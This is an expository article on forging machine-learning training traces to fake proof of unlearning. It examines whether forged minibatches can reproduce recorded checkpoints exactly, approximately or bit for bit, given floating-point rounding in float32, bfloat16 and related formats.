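# Whether neural network training can be forged exactly under finite-precision arithmetic

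## What is a forged training run, and when is a forgery exact?

A forged training run is a false record of how a developer trained a machine learning model. The developer trains the model on one dataset, then produces a record showing that the same model came from a different one. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, call this "counterfactual proof". Forgery matters mostly for privacy and copyright, because a developer may have to show that a particular person's data or a particular publisher's books were not used to train a model. Researchers have argued since 2021 over whether a dishonest developer can always produce such a record. They disagree partly about the facts, but also to a large extent about what counts as a match between the true record and the false one.

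### One step of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights; the symbol θ stands for all of them together. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. For each step the developer draws a minibatch, a small set of training examples, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions for those examples get worse. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

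θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(Bₜ; θₜ)

Bₜ is the minibatch at step t, η is the learning rate (0.01 in many forging experiments), and L is the average loss over the b examples in the minibatch. Forging relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. An example affects the weights only through its contribution to the average gradient at each step that uses it, and many different sets of numbers have the same average. If a developer swaps some examples for others with the same average gradient, the resulting weights are the same.

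A training trace is the sequence of pairs (θₜ, Bₜ), where θₜ is the checkpoint (the saved weights) at step t and Bₜ is the minibatch used to produce the next checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed such traces as evidence of work. A company could use one to show that it had trained a model that someone else stole, and a contractor could use one to show that it had carried out its part of a large training run. The prover (the party that trained the model) saves the weights every k steps, along with the indices of the examples in each minibatch, a signature that ties those indices to the actual data, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the k updates, and measures the distance between the result and the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if that distance is within a tolerance the verifier fixed in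 advance. Repeating every update would take about as much computation as training did, so the verifier checks only the largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the data).

Work on forging usually takes k = 1, with every checkpoint saved. The test for a step is then

‖θₜ₊₁ − g(θₜ, Bₜ)‖ ≤ ε

where g(θₜ, Bₜ) is the verifier's own recomputation of the SGD step and ε is the tolerance. The bars stand for Euclidean distance: square the difference in each weight, add up the squares, take the root. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call a trace valid if every step meets this condition, and Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri define a valid log in the same way in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023).

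The verifier needs a tolerance because an honest rerun often gives slightly different weights, usually by a millionth or less in ordinary 32-bit training. According to Fang and colleagues in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance must be above the reproduction error, which is the distance an honest recomputation produces, and far below a reference distance. The verifier estimates the reference distance by rerunning the whole training with different random choices and measuring how far apart the final weights are.

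Each recomputation starts from the recorded checkpoint, so a small error at one step does not carry over into the next. This helps an honest prover and a forger equally. According to Thudi and colleagues, a pass shows the verifier only that the next checkpoint is plausible given the listed minibatch, not that this minibatch produced it.

### Why a deletion request invites forgery

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to be forgotten, which they may invoke after a company has trained a model on their data. The company then has to make the model "unlearn" those examples. The clean way is to retrain from scratch without them, but Thudi and colleagues call this unaffordable to repeat for every request when the network is large. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) point out in *The Measure of Deception* that even a minor change to the data can lead training to a different solution,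 so an owner who likes the present model has another reason not to retrain.

If the owner says it has retrained, a verifier might reasonably ask for a training trace in which the deleted example never appears. Thudi and colleagues call this demand "proof of unlearning" and present it as a strawman. They object that the owner already has the original trace. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning against a thief who has only the final weights and would have to invent a whole history leading up to them. The owner can keep every checkpoint and edit only the minibatches that contained the example, normally one per epoch. After 20 epochs, that means editing 20 steps for each deleted example, even if the trace contains many thousands. If all the edited steps pass, the trace looks like the product of a retraining that never took place, and the model is unchanged.

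The owner could also use the same edited trace to dispute a claim based on membership inference, a family of techniques for telling from a model whether a given example was in its training data. The trace would be valid but would not contain the example.

### The forgery game

Suliman and colleagues turn the contest into a game between a verifier and an adversary, who stands for a dishonest model owner.

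1. The verifier trains a model on a dataset D and saves the trace with every checkpoint.
2. The verifier picks one step t at random.
3. The adversary, who has the whole trace and the dataset, hands over a forged minibatch Bₜ′ for that step.
4. The verifier rejects at once if Bₜ′ is identical to Bₜ, or if any example in it lies outside the valid domain.
5. Otherwise the verifier computes g(θₜ, Bₜ′) on its own hardware and measures the forging error, the distance between the result and the recorded θₜ₊₁.
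6. The verifier rejects if the forging error exceeds ε. If not, it accepts, and the adversary wins.

The valid domain is the set of inputs and labels that the task allows. For ordinary images, every pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255, and the label must be "one-hot", a list with a 1 for a single class and a 0 for all the others. Without this rule, the adversary could submit an image with a pixel value of −3.7 or a label that assigns 40 percent to "cat", which would make the equations for a matching gradient much easier to solve. The verifier can easily enforce the rule by checking the data.

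The game covers one randomly chosen step, but in a real deletion the owner must replace the example everywhere it occurs, including early steps, when gradients tend to be large. If each forged step had an independent 90 percent chance of passing, a deletion that touches 20 steps would pass a check of every step about 12 percent of the time. A verifier who rechecks only a sample of steps would catch fewer forgeries.

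In another respect, the game is easier than a deletion. Step 4 requires only that the forged minibatch differ from the original in at least one example, so the adversary may drop whichever example matters least, whereas a deletion request specifies which example to remove. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the deletion request in its version of the game. Given a list U of examples to delete, the forged minibatch must come from D without U and imitate a minibatch that contains at least one example from U. The two minibatches may differ in size.

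Wang and colleagues also compare gradients, whereas Suliman and colleagues compare weights. For plain SGD in real-number arithmetic, the forging error equals the learning rate η times the distance between the two gradients. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient mismatch of 10⁻² gives a forging error of 10⁻⁴. The ε values from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if they measure the same distance.

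### Three kinds of match

Wang and colleagues use "exact forgery" to mean ε = 0. A difference can be zero in real arithmetic but nonzero in a machine's finite-precision arithmetic, or the reverse, so it helps to have separate names for the two kinds of exactness.

Forging is *algebraically exact* if ∇L(B′; θ) = ∇L(B; θ) in real-number arithmetic, without rounding. It is *bit-exact* if a machine that processes B′ stores weights that match the recorded ones bit for bit. It is *approximate* if the machine stores weights that are close to the recorded ones but not equal.

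The first two would coincide if machines calculated with unlimited digits. In practice they use floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* describes the format as ubiquitous in computer systems. The common 32-bit format holds about seven decimal digits. Developers also use two 16-bit formats to speed up training, and these hold fewer digits. float16 has 10 bits for the digits, or very roughly three decimal digits, and bfloat16 has 7 bits, or very roughly two. After each operation the machine rounds the result to a number it can store.

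Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Rounding removes the 0.1 in the first sum. Computing an average gradient involves many additions, and the software on a graphics processor may do them in a different order from one run to the next.

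A model with two weights can show how the three kinds of match differ. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The gradient for one example is then (prediction − label) times (x₁, x₂). Both weights start at 0 and every example has the label 1, so each gradient is −(x₁, x₂). With three examples per minibatch and a learning rate of 0.03, the new weights are 0.01 times the sum of the three inputs. The machine running the model keeps three significant decimal digits and adds from left to right.

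The original minibatch is (100, 1), (0.4, 2), (0.3, 3), and someone asks the owner to delete (0.4, 2). The true sum is (100.7, 6), but the machine rounds 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 to 100, then rounds away the 0.3 in the same way. It records the weights (1.00, 0.06).

| Minibatch, in order of addition | True sum | Stored weights | Distance from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (100, 1), (0.4, 2), (0.3, 3) | (100.7, 6) | (1.00, 0.06) | 0 |
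| Forgery A: (100, 1), (0.6, 2), (0.1, 3) | (100.7, 6) | (1.01, 0.06) | 0.01 |
| Forgery B: (100, 1), (0.2, 2), (0.1, 3) | (100.3, 6) | (1.00, 0.06) | 0 |
| Forgery C: (100, 1), (2, 2), (0.1, 3) | (102.1, 6) | (1.02, 0.06) | 0.02 |
| Original in reverse: (0.3, 3), (0.4, 2), (100, 1) | (100.7, 6) | (1.01, 0.06) | 0.01 |

Forgery A is algebraically exact but not bit-exact, because 100.6 rounds up to 101, whereas 100.4 rounded down. Forgery B has the wrong gradient but still reproduces the record exactly. Forgery C is approximate and passes only if the verifier tolerates an error of 0.02.

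The last row is an honest rerun that adds in the opposite order. It differs from the record by 0.01, as Forgery A does. A verifier who sets ε = 0.01 to accept honest reruns therefore also accepts A, while one who sets ε = 0 rejects both and accepts B. Bit-exactness also depends on the machine. If the developer's hardware had added from right to left, the record would be (1.01, 0.06), and under that order A would match it bit for bit and B would not.

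Several disagreements in the literature come from confusing these senses. Thudi and colleagues write that two non-overlapping datasets can give "arbitrarily similar" weights, and that with finite floating-point storage this means identical weights. They prove that forgeable datasets exist for every positive tolerance, under certain assumptions about sampling. But the step from similar to identical holds only if the forger can reduce the distance below the gap between neighboring stored numbers, and the best forgeries in their experiments still had errors of about 10⁻⁶.

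Suliman and colleagues use "exact data forging" to mean that the gradients are equal in exact arithmetic, and they hold that any remaining error on a machine can be no larger than ordinary reproduction error. Forgery A fits that expectation, but other forgeries may not. When examples have very large entries that nearly cancel, rounding can wipe out most of their sum even if it is correct in exact arithmetic.

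In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues report checkpoints that they can prove unforgeable, though earlier methods had counted them as forgeable. They attribute the disagreement to "unspecified subtleties in definitions", which seems right. Their warning about algebraic precision applies to claims of unforgeability as well as claims of forgery. A proof that no other minibatch has the same gradient in real arithmetic does not, on its own, rule out a coincidence like Forgery B.

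### Where the forger may look

Papers on forging also make it easy to confuse the pools from which replacement examples come. One pool is D∖U, the examples that remain in the original dataset after the deletion. Thudi and colleagues draw many random minibatches from this pool and keep the one whose update lands closest to the recorded checkpoint. Every candidate consists of genuine examples, so the data itself doesn't look odd. The number of possible minibatches is finite but large. Wang and colleagues count about 3.3 × 10²³ possible minibatches of ten for a dataset of 1,024 examples with one deleted.

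The wider pool is the whole valid domain, which includes images that nobody ever took. With d pixels and n possible classes, there are 256ᵈ × n different examples. Suliman and colleagues calculate that images of just two pixels, with three classes and two examples per minibatch, give about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ minibatches. For the 28-by-28-pixel digits of MNIST, a standard test dataset, the number of possible images has nearly 1,900 digits. Dixit and colleagues let the forger go beyond the valid domain and choose data from anywhere in the surrounding space of real numbers, where most points are not valid images.

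Which pool a forger can use depends on what the verifier knew beforehand. In proof-of-learning, the prover publishes signatures of its training data with its proof after training. If the prover did this before the deletion request arrived, the verifier can detect an invented example because it matches none of the signatures. If the verifier first sees the data during the audit, the rule about the valid domain may be all that excludes invented examples. The game of Suliman and colleagues allows anything in the valid domain, while the game of Wang and colleagues allows only D∖U, so an impossibility result for one does not settle the other. Suliman and colleagues object that the 2023 unforgeability result shows that existing attacks, which search the remaining examples, cannot reach the same gradient, but leaves open whether examples from outside the dataset could.

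## Why did the first results suggest that forging is always possible?

The idea behind forging came from research on sabotage. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that someone who controls the choice and order of a model's training examples can damage the model without altering any of them. One of their methods picks ordinary examples whose average gradient is close to a chosen target. Thudi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the sabotage paper, reasoned that if ordinary examples can approximate a harmful gradient, they can presumably also approximate the gradient of a minibatch containing an example the model's owner wants to hide. They supported the idea with a proof and an experiment, and concluded that a training trace cannot establish which data a model was not trained on. Most later work on forging responds to that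 argument.

### The forging map

Thudi and colleagues define forging for whole datasets. Given two datasets, D and D′, and one set of initial weights, a forging map converts every trace that training on D could produce into a trace with the same checkpoints but with minibatches only from D′. The original traces have zero error, and each step of the converted traces must be reproducible to within ε. If such a map exists, D′ "forges" D with error ε. For a deletion request, D′ would be D without the deleted examples. A dishonest owner doesn't need a full map, because they have only one trace to edit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* simplifies the definition to the traces of a single model.

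It is easy to prove that forging is possible when a small change to an example causes only a small change in the update, because the owner can swap each example for a near copy. If the update never moves more than L times as far as the example does, any replacement within a distance of ε/L will pass. But a trace that contains a near copy of the deleted photograph would be unlikely to satisfy whoever asked for the deletion. Pixel values are also whole numbers, so for small ε there may be no other valid image that close. The main theorem relies on averaging instead, so it doesn't need near copies.

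### Why large minibatches give similar updates

From a fixed checkpoint θ, SGD on a single example x would produce the weights g(θ, x), and the result for a minibatch B, g(θ, B), is the average of these single-example results. If the owner draws examples independently from a fixed distribution, g(θ, x) varies randomly around some mean μ. Its total variance σ² is the sum of the variances of all the weights, which equals the average squared distance between g(θ, x) and μ. Averaging the results from b independent examples divides the variance of each weight by b, so the average squared distance between g(θ, B) and μ is σ²/b.

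Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches k times its average is at most 1/k. For the squared distance, this gives a many-dimensional version of Chebyshev's inequality:

P(‖g(θ, B) − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²)

If q denotes the right-hand side, the original update lies within ε of μ with probability at least 1 − q. If D′ comes from the same distribution, the same is true of the update from any minibatch in D′. Two updates that both lie within ε of μ lie within 2ε of each other, so a verifier with a tolerance of 2ε would accept one minibatch in place of the other. The forger can choose among n minibatches, and the probability that none of them gives an update within ε of μ is at most qⁿ. The forger therefore succeeds at one step with probability at least (1 − q)(1 − qⁿ).

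To forge a trace of m steps, the owner needs every step to succeed, and a forging map has to work for all α traces that D could produce. Thudi and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

P(D′ forges D with error 2ε) ≥ [(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα)

Here q is computed from the largest σ² at any checkpoint. As b grows, q goes to zero and the whole expression goes to 1. This gives their corollary for large minibatches: for any positive ε, with limits on the length and number of traces, the probability that D and D′ can forge each other approaches 1 as b goes to infinity.

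The proof multiplies probabilities across steps as if the steps were independent, although they reuse the same data. It also treats minibatch updates as random, although after the first epoch the checkpoints depend on those same minibatches. These gaps look repairable if the gradients are bounded and reasonably smooth, but the size of b is a more serious problem.

### What the bound gives at realistic sizes

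Suppose σ² is 10⁻⁴. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient of a single example is then typically about 1 away from the mean gradient. For ε = 10⁻⁶, q is 10⁸/b, so the theorem guarantees nothing until b exceeds 100 million, far more than the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set. Even if the forger has so many minibatches to choose from that qⁿ is negligible, the bound for one step reaches one half only at b = 2 × 10⁸.

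| ε | Guaranteed distance (2ε) | b at which the bound reaches one half | Compared with MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 200 | 1/300 of the images |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | a third of the images |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 million | 33 times the images |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 million | 3,300 times the images |

These figures are for one step. If a deletion affects 20 steps, a bound of one half per step multiplies out to about one in a million.

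The bound is loose because Markov's inequality has to hold for every distribution with the given variance, including ones much worse for the forger than real gradients. The proof also counts only forgeries that land near μ, whereas a real forger needs to land near the original update, which may be elsewhere, and can keep most of the original minibatch. Forgeries can therefore come much closer to the original update than the table suggests, and forging may still work even though real minibatches are far smaller than 200 million. But the theorem guarantees nothing at ordinary minibatch sizes and small tolerances, so only experiments or other proofs can settle whether forging works there.

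For two independent minibatches of size b, the average squared distance between the updates is exactly 2σ²/b, so the typical distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√b. Because this value is exact, a sharper inequality would not improve the rate. A forger who relied on averaging alone would need minibatches a hundred times larger for each additional decimal place of agreement.

### The existence theorem and its assumptions

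Thudi and colleagues note that b cannot exceed the number of examples the owner has. Their existence theorem gets around this by letting the owner collect more. The owner may choose b freely and draw fresh examples without limit, from a distribution in which each individual example has probability zero. Then, for every ε > 0 and almost every dataset D, there is a larger finite dataset that contains D, and that a separate finite dataset, with no examples in common, can forge with error ε. ("Almost every" means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero.)

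The theorem therefore applies to the enlarged dataset, not to D. An owner who has already trained on D with 100 examples per minibatch cannot use the theorem to forge that trace, because it covers a run with more data and larger minibatches. Being free to choose b helps only an owner who plans the forgery before training. The proof also gives no method for forging, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown what the forgeable datasets look like.

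Suliman and colleagues object that a real adversary cannot sample indefinitely and has no access to the underlying distribution. They add that the number of possible images is finite. If so, some images must have a probability above zero, and the proof no longer guarantees that the two datasets share no images. This hardly matters in practice for images of ordinary size, because accidental repeats are so unlikely, but it matters to an argument in which b goes to infinity.

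Shumailov and colleagues make a related argument in the sabotage paper, reasoning that the average gradient of a large minibatch is roughly normally distributed, so someone who keeps drawing minibatches will eventually get within ε of any target. A smaller ε takes more draws. This argument requires the gradients to vary in every direction. If the second entry of every gradient is twice the first, for example, no minibatch's average gradient will be close to (1, 1). Thudi and colleagues don't need this condition because their original and forged minibatches come from the same distribution, so both updates approach the same mean.

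But the problem returns when the forger can use only what is left of a fixed dataset. The gradients of N examples span at most N directions, and the network that Thudi and colleagues tested has 61,706 weights, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* gives a simple case where missing directions make forging impossible. In logistic regression, a basic two-class model, the gradient for an example is a multiple of the example itself. Suppose each minibatch holds one example, and the deleted example points in a direction that no combination of the others can reach. Unless the model already predicts the deleted example's label perfectly, every replacement misses the original update by at least some fixed distance, and a verifier with a smaller tolerance will reject them all. According to the paper, outliers in general are likely to cause the same trouble,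 because the remaining data may contain nothing with a similar gradient.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Thudi and colleagues tested forging with LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST. They took steps from different stages of training, chose an example to delete, and ran their random search on the remaining images. This differs from the theorem, which assumes fresh data.

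With 1,000 examples per minibatch, the forging error was about 10⁻⁶ in each of 100 trials. Searching a larger pool of images helped only a little, and so did refining the best minibatch one example at a time. Increasing the minibatch size, b, helped far more. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as b rose to 1,000, and more slowly after that, although the lowest error the paper gives for this test is about 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻⁶. Thudi and colleagues say the curve resembles 1/b, "modulo exponents", and see this as support for their theorem. Averaging alone would predict a slower decline, of 1/√b.

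They also restricted the search to random subsets of 1,000 images and still got errors below 10⁻⁴. If a verifier tolerated errors of that size, an owner could claim that the other 59,000 images in the dataset were not used in a step.

These results suggested that forging was possible and took little computation, since a random search had been enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* then scaled the method up and reported valid forgeries for at least 98.8 percent of the examples in MNIST and 87.8 percent in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. It counted a forgery as valid if the forged weights stayed close to the originals and membership inference attacks gave the same results for both models, which is a much weaker condition than a match to within rounding error.

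Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small enough depends on how it compares with the reproduction error. Thudi and colleagues report their errors before any hardware noise and describe the results as initial. Suliman and colleagues object that nobody had compared such errors with floating-point noise. In their later measurements, the forging errors were usually much larger than the noise.

### From arbitrarily close to identical

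The theorem does not justify the step from "arbitrarily similar" weights to identical ones in Thudi and colleagues' introduction. For each tolerance, it gives a minibatch size b large enough to meet that tolerance. In a recorded trace, b is already fixed, and the remaining data allow only finitely many minibatches of that size. The smallest forging error among them is either zero or a fixed positive number. The theorem does not determine which, and *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives conditions under which no exact match exists.

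A small forging error can still change many of the stored weights. An error of 10⁻⁶, spread evenly over the 61,706 weights of LeNet-5, is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per weight. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.1 are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so if all the weights were near 0.1, roughly half of them would round to a different stored value. For an even chance that every weight rounds to the same value, the forging error would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, about fifty thousand times smaller. Achieving that by averaging alone would take minibatches about two billion times larger. This rough estimate considers only the final rounding of each weight, not the rounding inside the gradient calculation. Even a forging error of exactly zero in real arithmetic doesn't guarantee equal bits, as Forgery A in the three-digit example showed.

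Thudi and colleagues separately prove that two datasets can forge each other with ε = 0 if and only if training on either one can produce the same sequences of checkpoints. Their probabilistic theorem doesn't yield such pairs, since it covers only positive values of ε. To conclude from it that traces are uninformative, they assume that the verifier cannot use ε = 0, "simply because of floating point precision". If a verifier can reproduce honest steps bit for bit, the conclusion no longer follows from the theorem. Otherwise, the forger only needs to keep the error below the verifier's chosen tolerance.

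Later papers often repeat the stronger version. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, write that the training trajectory in a forged proof "could remain identical to one that did incorporate the data". This is true of the checkpoints, which are copied into the trace, but the theorem guarantees only that the forged minibatches produce weights close to them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, reports that owners can swap data points and pass verification, but doesn't state the tolerance. Dixit and colleagues more carefully describe the result as a "similar model" from an alternative dataset.

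### Unlearning as a property of the procedure

Thudi and colleagues call the proper size of ε an open research question, probably with different answers for different cases, and decline to say what would be necessary or sufficient in practice. They also accept that a forgery may pass one verification scheme and fail another, so a verifier might reasonably settle for a scheme that stops all known attacks. They expect an arms race between forgers and verifiers if nothing else constrains training.

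They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm the owner ran, so outsiders need a way to check an owner's claim to have followed a certain procedure. This conclusion seems right for the final weights, whatever one thinks about ε. Suppose two people contributed identical photographs and one of them asks for deletion. Training on either copy gives the same weights, so nobody can tell from the weights whose copy the owner used. The argument is weaker for traces, because it depends on the verifier having to accept errors as large as those in the available forgeries.

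Thudi and colleagues doubt that simple rules would solve the problem. A ban on editing traces would fail because the owner could write a new trace, and a rule allowing only one training run would be hard to enforce. They recommend verifiable computation, which proves that a particular calculation ran on particular data. The verifier would also need evidence of where the data came from, because an owner could find forged minibatches and then actually run the calculation on them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* describes later systems of this kind, some built on secure hardware and others on cryptographic proofs, and cites their computing overhead as a significant obstacle to practical use.

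## How does rounding create and destroy exact matches?

In the three-digit example from the first section, Forgery A used the right gradient but did not reproduce the exact bits, which Forgery B matched despite using the wrong gradient. Matches like B's help a forger, and how common they are depends mainly on the size of an update compared with the gap between neighboring numbers that the machine can store.

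### Equal gradients, different bits

An algebraically exact forgery averages different gradients from the original, so its rounding errors differ even though the true totals agree. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that mathematically identical calculations may give different bits. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of the true sum, which is zero.

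Such differences do not always reach the stored weights. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) notes that some 32-bit differences disappear on conversion to a lower precision, while others survive. Adding a small update to a much larger weight can also remove a difference. For example, with a weight near 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, two calculations of the mean gradient might differ by 10⁻⁹, a plausible rounding error for a float32 gradient of 0.01. The two updates then differ by 10⁻¹¹, but neighboring float32 numbers near 0.1 are 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The new weights differ only if a rounding boundary lies between the two sums before they are rounded, which has a probability of about 0.13 percent.

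If each of LeNet-5's 61,706 weights behaved like this one, independently of the others, about 83 would differ, and the chance of a perfect match would be around 10⁻³⁶. The forged checkpoint would be about 7 × 10⁻⁸ from the recorded one, similar to the errors that Suliman and colleagues measured in honest reruns of LeNet. Late in training, gradients and their rounding errors may be a hundred times smaller. The average number of mismatched weights would then fall to 0.83, and an algebraically exact forgery would also be bit-exact about 44 percent of the time.

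A machine can avoid rounding during addition if it stores the running total with enough bits. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a 2,098-bit accumulator can add 64-bit numbers exactly and round once at the end, but this takes several times the usual work. In the three-digit example, exact addition would give 100.7 for the original minibatch, its reversed version and Forgery A. That rounds to 101, so all three would produce the same weights. Forgery B, with a sum of 100.3, would no longer match. In a real network, the machine would still round while computing each example's gradient, so exact addition would not preserve every algebraic match.

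### When an update vanishes

Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at each power. The number 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8. In that range, float32, which has 23 fraction bits, has a spacing of (1/16)/2²³, or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. bfloat16 has 7 fraction bits, so its spacing is (1/16)/2⁷, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴.

A stored weight is always a number its format can represent. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) states that if the machine rounds to the nearest such number, an update smaller than half the spacing between them leaves the weight unchanged. In plain SGD the update is the learning rate times the mean gradient, so the weight stays the same when the mean gradient is smaller than half the spacing divided by the learning rate. The table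 gives this threshold for a weight of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01. Its last row is E4M3, an 8-bit format with three bits for the digits.

| Format | Spacing near 0.1 | Half the spacing | Update vanishes if the mean gradient is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| float16 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0031 |
| bfloat16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.024 |
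| 8-bit E4M3 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.39 |

In bfloat16, any minibatch whose mean gradient for this weight lies between −0.024 and 0.024 leaves the weight unchanged. Larger gradients change it, but each new value corresponds to a range of gradients about 0.049 wide. The forger therefore needs a minibatch whose gradient vector falls inside a box, rather than one that matches an exact point, and each side of the box is 65,536 times longer in bfloat16 than in float32.

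Coarser rounding could turn existing approximate forgeries into bit-exact ones. If every weight is near 0.1 and has the same error, as assumed earlier, the best forgeries that Thudi and colleagues found would change about half of LeNet-5's stored float32 values. In bfloat16, each weight would have about an 8 in a million chance of rounding differently. On average, half a weight in the whole network would differ, and about 60 percent of the forgeries would match bit for bit. In a format this coarse, Thudi and colleagues' remark that arbitrarily similar weights are identical in finite storage would often be true in practice.

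The estimate probably makes forgery look easier than it is. It assumes that the machine calculates gradients accurately and only stores the results coarsely. Many weights in a real network are also much smaller than 0.1 and have finer spacing, 64 times finer near 0.001. Almost any update changes a weight that is exactly zero, as many networks' bias terms are at the start of training.

### Examples that contribute almost nothing

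Rounding can also remove an example's gradient before it reaches the weights. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the network's score for each class into a probability by dividing the exponential of that score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. With the usual loss, the gradient for each class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class.

When a network is very confident, the exponential for the correct class is so large that adding the others does not change the rounded sum. The probability is then exactly 1 and the gradient for that class exactly 0, as *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) describes. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) calculates that in two-class problems this occurs once the correct score exceeds the other by about 5.5 in bfloat16 or 16.6 in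 float32. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic and found that a large fraction of the examples eventually reached this state, sooner in lower precision.

If an example's whole gradient were zero, the owner could swap in any other example with a zero gradient and get the same bits without a search. But the gradients for the wrong classes stay nonzero, as *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) explains, until they are too small for the format to represent. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) calculates that in float32 this takes a gap of about 103 between the scores, equivalent to a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁵.

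At a gap of 16.6, the wrong-class gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is below the float32 threshold of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a weight of 0.1, unless a large activation (the signal passing through that part of the network) multiplies it. A minibatch of only such examples would leave many of the larger weights unchanged. Swapping an example in a mixed minibatch is less safe, because even a tiny contribution can push a weight across a rounding boundary if the other examples have already brought it close. An owner who wants to delete an example also has to replace it in early steps, before the network became confident.

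### Float32 copies and random rounding

Developers who train in 16-bit formats usually avoid losing small updates by keeping a float32 copy of the weights, called master weights. The optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) changes the master weights, and the machine rounds them to 16 bits for the network's calculations. Suppose a master weight starts on a bfloat16 value near 0.1 and grows by 10⁻⁵ at each step. The bfloat16 copy stays the same for 24 steps, then jumps by 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ on the 25th, when the accumulated change passes half the spacing between neighboring bfloat16 values.

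If a training trace contained only the bfloat16 copies, an honest developer would fail verification. A verifier who recomputed step 25 from the copy would start without the accumulated 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and compute no change, although the trace records a jump. The trace therefore has to include the master weights, and a forger has to match them too. For a weight of 0.1, this lowers the threshold from 0.024 back to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷.

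Nazemi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning and found that 99.42 percent of its weights were unchanged after the first step in bfloat16, compared with 95.35 percent in float16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of bfloat16 weights were unchanged per step in five models, even though about 99 percent of the gradient entries were nonzero. Both measurements are of the rounded copies, and the float32 master weights continued to accumulate small changes.

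Both teams also used learning rates thousands of times lower than the 0.01 common in forging experiments, and the Adam optimizer instead of plain SGD. Adam rescales each gradient so that the update is usually about as large as the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky put the largest possible one-step update at ten times the learning rate, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ in their runs. For weights above roughly 0.008, half the bfloat16 spacing is at least that large. If the master value of such a weight starts exactly on a bfloat16 value, no minibatch can change its bfloat16 copy in one step.

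Adam complicates forgery in another way, because it keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Even if a forged minibatch leaves every weight at the right value, it will usually produce different averages. The verifier needs them to recompute the next step, so a complete trace includes them and the forger has to match them too.

Stochastic rounding is an alternative that can do without master weights. When a result w lies between neighboring storable numbers w⁻ and w⁺, the machine chooses between them at random:

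P(round up) = (w − w⁻)/(w⁺ − w⁻)

With stochastic rounding, adding 10⁻⁵ to a bfloat16 weight near 0.1 raises it by 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ about 2 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average change is correct. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reports better results with this method than with mixed precision or ordinary bfloat16 rounding.

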